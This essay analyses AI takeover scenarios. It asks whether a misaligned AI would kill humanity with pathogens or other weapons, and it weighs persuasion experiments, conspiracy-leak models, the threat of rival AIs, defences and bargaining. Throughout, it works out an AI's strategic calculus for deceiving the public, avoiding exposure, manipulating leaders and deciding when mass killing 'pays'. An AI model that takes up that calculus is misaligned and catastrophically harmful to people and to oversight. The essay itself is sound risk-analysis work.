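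The case for a mass weapon is stronger if the AI cannot tell who is dangerous. An engineer who supports the AI today might change her mind next year, and a student nobody is watching might turn out to be brilliant. An AI worried about such people would want to remove a large population, including people it has already persuaded, because of what any one of them might do later.

### The people a weapon misses

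The pathogen in *AI 2027* also leaves survivors in bunkers and submarines, and Consensus-1 needs drones to kill them. It has drones because humans spent two years helping it build a robot economy. An AI with the same pathogen but no robots would have to leave those survivors alive.

The people who survive a weapon could be the ones most able to retaliate. Governments put missiles in submarines and leaders in bunkers so that both can survive an attack and strike back. In Joshua Clymer's story, the plague kills billions of people who were no threat to the AI, U3, but some of the few who were a threat survive, and the American and Chinese governments can still launch nuclear missiles.

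In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes a study he led on whether an AI could kill every human. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by analysing how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone was left to rebuild.

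Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, Vermeer writes, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. People live too far apart for the warheads to target them all, and there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the team found "no plausible way" for an AI to overcome the existing constraints.

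Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer points out that, as with persuasion, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 4,000 survivors would mean killing 99.99995% of humanity. In Scientific American he says that near-total lethality is probably achievable, but that some communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to reach them. The study is a little more cautious. In the passage The Sociable quotes, the researchers could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

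Ordinary climate change would also leave survivors, who could move towards the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and the team concluded that deliberately producing them on a vast scale could make the Earth uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they could not say how AI would be instrumental in it. Of the three methods, only this one would leave almost no holdouts, because everyone shares one atmosphere. But the AI would have to hide an enormous industrial project from people who would presumably try to stop it.

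The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, so failing to refute it would not be very reassuring. More usefully, the team concluded that in each of the three cases an AI would fail unless it aimed at extinction, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help it, concealed what it was doing, and could keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI preparing a weapon still has to persuade people. Until robots can do all the work, it needs someone to supply the equipment and someone else to avoid asking about it. It needs far fewer people than an AI trying to win an election, but it can tolerate far fewer failures, because it might not survive being found out before the weapon is finished. Suppose 50 people could notice the plan, and each has a 99% chance of keeping quiet. If they act independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is only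 about 60%.

The AI would most need to operate without people after the initial attack, and a robot economy would let it do so. It would still have to hunt for isolated communities just when the infrastructure that AI currently depends on is expected to shut down, according to The Sociable's report on the study.

One of the Existential Risk Observatory's two main complaints about the study is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. A commenter replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have offered a concrete example of another method. The Observatory offered none, so this complaint is hard to assess. An AI might well find a method that nobody has thought of, but we cannot tell from this possibility how many people the method would miss.

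The other complaint seems stronger. RAND tested whether an AI could kill everyone directly, whereas the Observatory thinks an AI could take control first and kill people later, by any means and over any length of time. Survivors on an island would then have no safe period in which to recover. This makes extinction considerably easier, but it also changes the weapon's purpose. Holdouts who could not prevent the takeover and cannot reverse it are no longer an obstacle to control, so the AI would need some other motive to kill them.

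The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems are incapable of making humanity lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports this finding and lists what would have to improve for that to change: long-term planning, concealment, evading oversight, access to real-world systems and resistance to shutdown. It also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so these abilities are no longer purely hypothetical.

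### Defences in a world with better medicine

RAND considered an attack on a population much like today's. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* makes the same assumption without justification. In *My response to AI 2027 (2025)*, he accepts for the sake of argument that superhuman AI arrives on schedule, but objects that the leading AI then gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that a world that can do this should also be good at stopping infections.

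Buterin begins with technologies already in development. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut the airborne spread of disease by a factor of four. Spread could fall by another factor of three if infected people learned of their infection immediately and stayed home, and a simple boost to the immune system in the airways might give a further factor of 1.5. These factors multiply to 18, and Buterin estimates a total reduction of perhaps ten to twenty times.

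Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by how many people each patient infects in a population without immunity. An outbreak dies out when precautions push this number below one. Buterin says his measures would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. The usual estimate for measles is 12 to 18, so an 18-fold reduction would be about enough, but a tenfold one would not. His estimate also assumes that nearly everyone has and uses the equipment. Even so, he calls these figures far from the best possible, and he expects sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses to make a silent worldwide infection very hard.

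Buterin argues that an attack with a high chance of partly failing might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position, not that humans would win. This seems particularly relevant to Consensus-1, which, according to *AI 2027*, delays its betrayal for so long because it cares so much about reliable success. Buterin still thinks a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. His estimates also leave out the scenario's mosquito-sized killer drones, though he considers these easier to defend against and unlikely to bring a sudden victory.

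The defences work only if local authorities run physical security and the AI does not control all of those authorities. The AI must also be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences. If it has already persuaded people that filters are a waste of money and that anyone who buys them is a crank, its weapon will work much better, and the households most likely to survive will be the ones it failed to persuade.

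Buterin proposes protecting people against this kind of influence by giving each person a locally run AI that is loyal to them and can point out manipulation. He doubts that everyone could have one in time, but thinks it may be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. If an AI needs only the right people to agree, its opponents have fairly few people to protect.

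### The replies from the scenario's writers

In comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027 (2025)*, Kokotajlo's main reply is that nobody in the race ending could build these defences. Humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He imagines the leading AIs and their companies absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors during 2028, although the scenario does not describe this. The new medicine then comes almost entirely from misaligned AIs, which can leave out whatever would protect people from them. Politicians could not get loyal assistants either, because no rival to OpenBrain has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable as OpenBrain's.

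A world can have a cure for cancer and no protection against a new plague, without inconsistency, if the same AI controls medical research and opposes developing that protection. The weapon therefore works because the AI has already won politically. Kokotajlo agrees that if OpenBrain had a strong rival with a trustworthy AI, careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including a biological one.

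The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that an AI could neglect defence without arousing suspicion. OpenBrain's employees do not want to die, so they could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. A good idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo compares this with OpenAI today. Outside experts could list many ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and he thinks the company is probably pursuing few of the best ones. People do not treat this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about what the company should do.

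Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, replies that a whole company demanding something of its own AI would have much more leverage than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepts this, saying he had been imagining a few worried junior employees and a leadership that trusts Agent-5. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's writers, adds that the AIs would have to stop people from discovering how to tell whether an AI is aligned. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than humans.

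They also disagree about how much a small lead is worth. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, while Davidson thinks six months hardly matters when physical defences and robot armies take years to build. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that it depends on how AI improves. A 10% lead stays at 10% if both AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, but it widens if growth speeds up as an AI becomes more capable. For example, if each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, then by the time the one behind has grown tenfold, the leader has grown a hundredfold and is 11 times as capable. This would leave Buterin's defenders with very little time.

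Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, questioned whether people build defences early even when they can. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of psychosis that other AIs had induced, and why nobody had built one beforehand. This is a single example, but in it people were slow to act even though no superintelligence was trying to stop them.

Kokotajlo suspects that real events would be messier than the scenario, which he and his colleagues had to keep short and simple, and he can imagine a war instead of a single biological strike. He still expects humanity to lose. He says France might protect its power grid and networks, but it would also have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in American and Chinese factories. In that version, the pathogen can miss many people without changing the result, because the AI wins through its industrial capacity.

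A commenter, Viliam, goes further and argues that survivors would not matter. People in a bunker would reveal themselves as soon as they acted. Even if they stayed hidden for decades and had a small loyal AI, they could not build an economy strong enough to win a war. This reasonably supports the claim that the AI would win, but it makes holdouts a poor explanation for the attack. If well-equipped survivors with their own AI are harmless after a war, an AI that already controlled the world's armies and factories had little to fear from the same people when they were only criticising it online.

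## Why influence over a whole population is unreliable

An AI can lose people it has already won over. To move a whole population by persuasion, it has to reach people, change their minds, keep them persuaded until it needs them, and then get them to act. If the campaign depends on deception, the AI also has to keep anyone from exposing it before then. A pathogen also has to reach people before anyone raises the alarm, but it doesn't have to change their minds or get them to act.

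Researchers have measured several of these steps with existing language models, mostly by having people discuss politics with one.

### What a conversation with an AI can do

In an early result, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. Such believers had a reputation for being hard to persuade, and Grimes (2016) had written in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* that some were so invested that no reasoning would shift them. Costello and others have since found that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

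*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a language model that argued for an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points therefore means that average agreement was 10 points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

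A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8.3 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective models, instructions and training methods could move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the factual claims in those most persuasive conversations were inaccurate.

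The study gives little support to the idea that an AI could persuade anyone by finding the right words for that person. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points. At that rate, another 50 points would take about 31 tenfold increases, which is more computing power than anyone could ever build. The trend is a poor guide to later systems, though, because the training a developer adds after the initial run can matter more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

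*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The best performers could win £1,000.

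| Human persuaders | Average shift in listeners' opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then scored 9.7 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1.

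The AI finally lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write about as little and as slowly as a debater. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Its usual conversations contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with 12 when it was slowed down, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

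This ability is less mysterious than superpersuasion. The AI persuades better than a human because it gives people more reasons than a human could type in the same time. Fifteen minutes of this shifts the average person's view by about an eighth of the scale.

In the last experiment, participants who had earned a £1 bonus talked either to an AI or to a canvasser from a British firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of the bonus. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

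### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. That is a lot for one short conversation, but most of the effect had gone.

In the later study, which had a longer follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, and the researchers detected no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

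An AI could try to make up for this by talking to people again. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The shift would eventually reach about 21.5 points after each conversation and fall to 8.6 before the next. At 14 minutes each, the conversations would take less than three hours of each person's year. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations add up this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question still to be tested.

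The AI could easily spare the time to talk, but getting people to keep listening might be hard. The effect would fade after a month without a conversation, and the people who stopped replying might well be the ones with the most doubts.

### A worked example

The shares of people who continue past each step multiply, so a campaign can do fairly well at every step and still end with few people. Suppose 10 million people oppose letting an AI run their government, and the AI wants them to sign a petition in favour of it.

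| Step | Share who get through | Where the figure comes from | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have a real conversation with the AI | 50% | Assumption | 5 million |
| They come to support its position | 48% | Initial opponents who ended up in support after talking to an AI in the 2026 experiments | 2.4 million |
| They still support it a month later | 40% | Roughly what remained of GPT-4o's effect after a month | 960,000 |
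| They sign | 20% | Borrowed from a separate experiment on real petitions | 192,000 |

About 1.9% of the original opponents sign. If the AI needs them to sign ten months later, and only 14% of its effect remains, the number who sign falls to about 67,000, or 0.7%.

These figures are not fully comparable. The 48% probably includes some people who would have changed sides after any conversation. The survival rates describe the average shift in opinion, whereas the example treats them as a share of converts. The experiments also took place in Britain and covered ordinary policy questions, but people may feel more strongly about who governs them.

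*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Talking to an AI increased the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But there was no evidence that the AI's effects on opinions and on behaviour were correlated. Providing information worked best for changing opinions but did not have the same advantage for prompting action.

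An AI that wanted only signatures could therefore skip two of the steps. If it asked for the signature at the end of the conversation, it would not matter much whether the person still agreed a month later. Reaching half of the 10 million and getting a fifth of those to sign would produce a million signatures, more than five times as many. This could be quite useful for winning a vote on a particular day, but less useful for governing people for decades, because they would have to keep complying after the conversation's effect had worn off.

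A much better persuader would still fail with some people. If 90% of people got through each of the four steps, about 66% would get through all of them. For 99.9% to get through all four, each step would have to succeed about 99.975% of the time.

### What the experiments cannot show

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most had agreed to talk about politics for pay. The results therefore leave out people who would never volunteer for such a conversation, and who may be harder to reach and to persuade. Both studies on political opinions describe this as a serious limit on AI persuasion in practice. According to the 2025 study, people probably wouldn't keep up long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. According to the 2026 study, messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so an ordinary argument that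 everyone hears may persuade more people than an excellent one that few finish reading.

The stakes in these experiments were low, such as losing part of a £1 bonus. No participant was asked to give up power, such as command of an army or a seat in parliament. A general asked to put an AI in charge of his missiles has colleagues, training and a career that give him reasons to hesitate, and he has time to consult someone else.

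The experiments may understate AI persuasion in other ways. They paired strangers for about 15 minutes, while some people will have used the same chatbot every day for three years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people might be more easily persuaded by someone they already know and trust, such as a friend or doctor, than by the strangers in the experiments. An AI assistant could come to be known and trusted too. Research they cite has so far found that telling people an AI wrote a message does not make it less persuasive, so a label would probably not protect anyone.

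### Failures that happen together

An AI could plan for ordinary losses by starting with more supporters than it needs, but a failure that affects all of them at once is harder to plan for.

Suppose an AI relies on 1,000 local officials and needs at least 600 of them to stay loyal. If each has a 95% chance of staying and they decide independently, about 950 will stay, give or take a couple of dozen, so the AI will almost certainly have enough. Now suppose that all 1,000 support it because of the same false claim, and that they will all leave if the claim is discredited. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected number who stay is still 950, but the AI could lose all of them at once.

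Opinions in a real population share many causes. People follow the same news and discuss it at work, and messages from friends can be unusually persuasive. If a newspaper proves that the AI lied to pensioners about their savings, every other group has a reason to doubt what the AI has told them.

A larger persuasion campaign is more likely to be exposed because it involves more contacts with people. If each contact has a small chance q of leading to exposure, and the contacts are independent, the chance of at least one exposure in n contacts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is one in a million, a campaign that makes a million contacts has about a 63% chance of being exposed at least once.

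| Contacts | Chance of at least one exposure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 5 million | 99.3% |

If the AI spoke with 50 million people every month, it would make 600 million contacts a year. To keep the yearly chance of exposure below 5%, it would have to keep q, the chance that any one contact exposes the campaign, below about one in 12 billion. Repeated conversations keep opinions from fading, but they also make the campaign much harder to hide.

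Exposure is a danger to campaigns that rely on lies or incompatible promises. If an AI tells everyone the same true things, its critics can publish every word and people may like it more. But if it assures miners that their jobs are safe and tells their neighbours that the mine will close, it will be caught once a miner and a neighbour compare messages. The AI could lower this risk by avoiding contradictions, but then it could no longer tell each group what it wants to hear. Judging by the evidence on tailoring, that might make it only slightly less persuasive.

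The risk also accumulates over time. Suppose control by persuasion has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. Over 50 years, the chance of collapse is about 64%. An attack with a one-time 10% chance of failure would be safer for any AI planning more than about five years ahead. This is probably the best argument for force from the unreliability of influence, since an AI might care a great deal about the distant future. But it depends on the yearly risk staying at 2% after the AI has acquired its own soldiers and robots.

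### How long people keep secrets

Grimes built a mathematical model of how long a group can keep a secret, to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable.

Grimes's model starts with N people who know the secret, each with a probability p of revealing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. He treats φ as the leak rate, so if N stays constant, the chance of exposure within t years is L = 1 − e^(−φt).

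To estimate p, Grimes took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The National Security Agency's internet surveillance lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it, and he assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about it. That case and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, each gave a rate of about four leaks per million people per year. Flawed forensic work at the FBI gave a rate about 60 times higher. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, but only 125 could do so for a century.

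The model suits organisations better than whole populations. Because φ cannot exceed 1, even a conspiracy of many millions would, under the model, have a 37% chance of getting through its first year, which is hard to believe.

In *Correction* (2016), Grimes acknowledged that his original equations were wrong for groups whose numbers change, for example because members die. He said that this did not affect his conclusions, which assumed a group of constant size. A reader argued in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* that if a major mathematical error made no difference to the results, the study had never tested the model on cases where the error would matter, such as secrets old enough for the people keeping them to have died.

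Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes accepts that this could bias his estimate upwards, but he thinks his other assumptions more than compensate, particularly the assumption that entire workforces knew the secret. Hagen replies that Grimes also counts entire workforces when he applies the model. For the Moon landings, Grimes includes all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, although Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough to fake them.

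Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these three secrets were insiders at the institutions who had taken no part in them, but found out and were appalled. This matters for an AI because its closest accomplices could be copies of itself, which would not confess out of guilt. An auditor or a puzzled engineer would be most likely to expose it, and a count of conspirators includes neither.

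Even if the model were right, its estimates vary too widely to settle much. Suppose 1,000 people know enough to expose an AI, and it needs two years. The chance of exposure is about 0.8% at Grimes's lowest leak rate and about 35% at his highest. The higher risk might lead an AI to look for another plan, but the lower one would hardly deter it.

Exposure does not always end a conspiracy. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, yet the study went on for decades. Hagen argues that a conspiracy may survive exposure if most of the relevant people disbelieve the story or feel powerless to act. In Clymer's story, officials hear an accurate accusation against U3 and dismiss it as a competitor's complaint.

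The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen also cites, raises the objection that matters most for takeover stories, which is that a secret has to last only until the conspirators have what they want. An AI that deceives the public while its robot economy grows needs the deception to hold for perhaps a few years. After that, people may discover everything and still be unable to act on it. So unreliable influence gives an AI a good reason to acquire armies and factories quickly, and perhaps to use force if someone exposes it too early. It gives the AI much less reason to kill everyone once they are working.

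### A more capable AI with a smaller audience

The systems in these experiments are far weaker than the AIs in the stories, which are superintelligent or close to it, and nobody has measured how persuasive such an AI would be. Today's models get their advantage by supplying many claims quickly, and there may be a limit to how many claims a person can take in. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that predict hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. But the experiments cannot rule out that a superintelligence would find methods that today's models never use.

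A future AI might also control the channels through which people hear about it. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so the worked example's assumption that the AI reaches half of its opponents could then be much too low. An AI that ran the search engines and summarised the news could also stop a damaging story in one town from spreading and undoing its work in the next.

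This kind of control would leave the AI dependent on one source of trust. If everyone learned about the world from the same AI, they would be less likely to discover that it had been lying, but the discovery would do more damage because they would have reason to doubt everything else they learned from it.

The strongest reason to doubt that population-wide figures matter is that an AI may need to persuade only a few people at the top. Talking to 500 ministers, generals and executives 200 times each would take only 100,000 conversations. If each conversation carried a one-in-a-million chance of exposure, the AI would have a 9.5% chance of being found out. The fading of persuasive effects would hardly matter either, because people who consult the AI every day never go a month without hearing from it.

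Powerful people may be better at noticing deception, though, and they have staff and intelligence services to help them. If the chance of exposure per conversation rose to one in 10,000, the same 100,000 conversations would almost certainly expose the AI. We can learn very little from the experiments about which figure is closer, because the participants were online volunteers rather than senior officials. With a small audience, the AI doesn't have to reach everyone, but each failure is more serious.

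### Using one AI to check another

People might be better able to resist a persuasive AI if they had help. Buterin proposes that they use locally run AIs that are loyal to them, so that a superintelligent persuader would face a person assisted by a slightly less superintelligent analyser. He cites an early example from Taiwan, an app called Message Checker that scans messages on the user's own phone, and thinks protection against scams could provide a market for better ones. He also favours a more fragmented internet, in which no single source can reach everyone. This would make the AI's campaign harder to run. It would also make a failure in one part less likely to spread to the others, which could help either the AI or the people resisting it.

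Researchers studying persuasion have already built something like a simple analyser. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), so an assistant could catch many of the falsehoods that people miss.

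Catching an AI's false claims would remove only part of its influence. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so an AI could keep most of its influence by choosing true facts that favoured its side. A useful analyser would also have to point out what the persuader had omitted and what it stood to gain. This takes judgement about people's interests, and a misaligned analyser could misjudge those interests in ways its user would not notice.

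Kokotajlo replies that nobody in the race ending of *AI 2027* knows how to make such an AI, though academics or smaller companies might work out in 2028 how to make an AI of roughly human ability loyal to people. He thinks this would come too late, and OpenBrain's AIs could slow the work with regulation and distractions. The main Chinese developer may have an AI capable enough to analyse what Agent-5 says, but that AI is also misaligned, and American leaders would have no good reason to trust it even if it weren't.

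He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, including who builds the analysers and when. He predicted that Buterin would struggle with the dates, because by the time anyone can build the analysers, the leading AI may already be undermining the builders.

This reply is convincing within the story but weaker as a general argument against analysers, because it assumes that every AI near the frontier is misaligned and that the leader is already far ahead. A world with one trustworthy AI only slightly behind the leader would be much closer to the one Buterin has in mind.

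Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, doubts that more developers would be enough to produce that world. Even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, and he notes that contaminated data has already made one company's AI behave like another's. The analysers' failures would then be correlated, as the failures of a persuasion campaign can be, so consulting five assistants with the same fault would make a minister little safer than consulting one.

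## The risk that living humans build a rival AI

People who could never defeat a superintelligence themselves might still be able to build a second one that could. They would know it was possible because they had done it once. An AI that had no armies left to fight or elections left to win would still have to consider this risk, even if nobody wished it harm.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives the risk that humans build a rival AI as a further reason for an indifferent AI to kill people, besides using their matter and energy. He thinks killing them would probably be easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure robust against whatever superintelligence they built next. In a footnote, he considers whether the AI could instead watch people closely and stop them. It would then have to detect every attempt while people worked to defeat its monitoring, and Soares asks,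 "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He calls the post a collection of basic points and doesn't estimate how large the danger would be.

The argument applies even to people the AI has won over. A company's engineers might admire the ruling AI and consult it every day, but still train a faster system to sell to hospitals. If their methods are no better than the ones that gave the first AI its unintended goals, the new system could end up with different unintended goals and start competing for the same chips and power stations, although none of the engineers meant to rebel.

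An AI could try to persuade everyone to stop training new systems, but a single capable team that ignored it might still build a rival. Killing only today's experts would not prevent this for long, since they have published much of what they know and students could learn it. The risk of a rival AI therefore explains the killing of whole populations better than a few stubborn officials do.

### When killing would pay

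Whether killing makes sense for the AI depends on how it compares with letting people live. Let r be the chance that the AI loses power if humans live, and s the chance that it loses power even after killing them, perhaps to a rival that already has its own robots. Let f be the chance that the attack fails and exposes the AI, and h the value of the human help it would lose, as a share of everything it hopes to gain. Killing pays only if

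r − s > f + h

This simplification assumes that the AI loses everything if an attack fails. It also adds risks that strictly should be multiplied, though that makes little difference when they are small.

All the numbers in the table are invented. In the first row, robots do nearly all the work and the AI monitors people only loosely. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Situation | r | s | f | h | Result |
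|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots do nearly all the work | 3% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 2.5 is more than 1.5, so killing pays |
| The AI also controls every chip factory | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 is less than 1.5, so it does not |
| People have good defences against disease | 3% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.5% | 2.5 is less than 3.5, so it does not |
| The AI still needs human technicians | 3% | 0.5% | 1% | 40% | 2.5 is less than 41, so it does not |

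The right-hand side is 41 in the last row, so an AI that depends on technicians would need to face an enormous threat to justify killing them. The second row matters more for Soares's argument because it shows that killing people has to serve the AI better than its best way of controlling them, which is a harder test than comparing killing them with leaving them alone.

Controlling people also uses resources. If c is the value of those resources, the AI does better by killing people when r − s + c > f + h. In the second row, that would happen if c were more than 1% of everything the AI hoped to gain.

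Replying to Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks far fewer resources would be needed. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent police for every human would use few resources compared with keeping the human alive, and could also serve as support staff.

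Neither of them gives a calculation, and both have in mind an AI that already controls a vast economy. An AI with a few thousand robots could not guard every human. Christiano accepts that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, so he and Soares disagree less about weak AIs than about very powerful ones.

### Preventing a rival without killing anyone

Controlling chips and data centres is probably the most practical alternative, because training a powerful AI takes many chips and a lot of electricity. An AI taking this approach would have to control the chip factories and find the chips people already own. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, so a hidden stock would gradually wear out if its owners could not replace it.

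AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario includes such controls in the treaty that follows the bargain between its AIs. Governments first shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use them for training. Foreign inspectors stay on site, and intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared computing power below 5% of the total. Making enough new chips that will run only the AI enforcing the treaty takes nearly a year. In the meantime, the economy is in disarray, and some people talk about pulling out of the treaty.

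These controls would fail if someone learned to train a powerful AI on far fewer chips, because the undeclared 5% might then be enough. The AI would therefore also need surveillance that could detect a project while it was still small enough to stop. In the scenario, the monitoring for hidden data centres and laboratories is stifling but bearable. An AI might not need robots to make arrests, since police officers already detain people when a database shows a warrant. But heavy surveillance could turn contented people into opponents, some of whom would know how the monitoring worked.

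An AI could instead get governments to outlaw its rivals. It wouldn't have to lie much, since people who fear misaligned AI already have good reasons to want a ban on training more powerful systems, and such a ban would protect whichever AI was already in charge. But every country with enough chips to train a rival would have to enforce the ban, and keep enforcing it after a change of government.

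AIs might even support a ban for the same reason people do. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that early AIs, smarter than people but well short of superintelligence, might not know how to make a superintelligence safe for anyone, including themselves. Influential groups of them could then impose a long pause. The essay acknowledges that a reckless company might build a superintelligence before the pause took effect. One commenter finds an AI-imposed pause unlikely and expects any sufficiently capable AI to favour faster progress.

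Making people depend on an AI would take longer to work, but it might need less policing. If the AI ran the power grid, designed the chips and wrote the software, anyone building a rival would have to use tools it controlled. Switching it off would also harm people almost as much as it harmed the AI.

People might eventually lose the necessary skills too. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in workers' heads. Lee raises this as a difficulty for AIs that want to replace people, but people who wanted to replace the AI would face the same difficulty a generation after robots had taken over the factories. A cautious government could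 prevent this loss of skills by keeping some engineers and factories of its own, and a rival AI that already existed could supply the missing knowledge.

### Why a bargain might not hold

An AI could also make a deal with a rival, or with the people who might build one. The deal would hold only if each side could check that the other was keeping it and neither could gain by breaking it later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists tools that AIs might develop for this, such as methods of looking inside one another to verify a commitment. The AIs could also jointly train a successor and bargain over its instructions. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs similarly design Consensus-1 to enforce their deal, but they are not entirely confident that it has the goals they intended.

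The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises his two main answers. States have private information about their own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. They also have trouble committing to an agreement.

Another invented example shows the commitment problem. An AI and humanity are dividing something worth 100. A war would destroy 20 of it, and the AI has an 80% chance of winning the rest. Fighting is therefore worth 64 to the AI and 16 to humans, and both would prefer any deal that gives the AI between 64 and 84. But if humans will have a rival AI on their side next year, the odds will be even and fighting will be worth 40 to each side. Humans could then demand a new deal that left the first AI with slightly more than 40. The first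 AI therefore does better by fighting now, unless humans can bind themselves never to build the rival.

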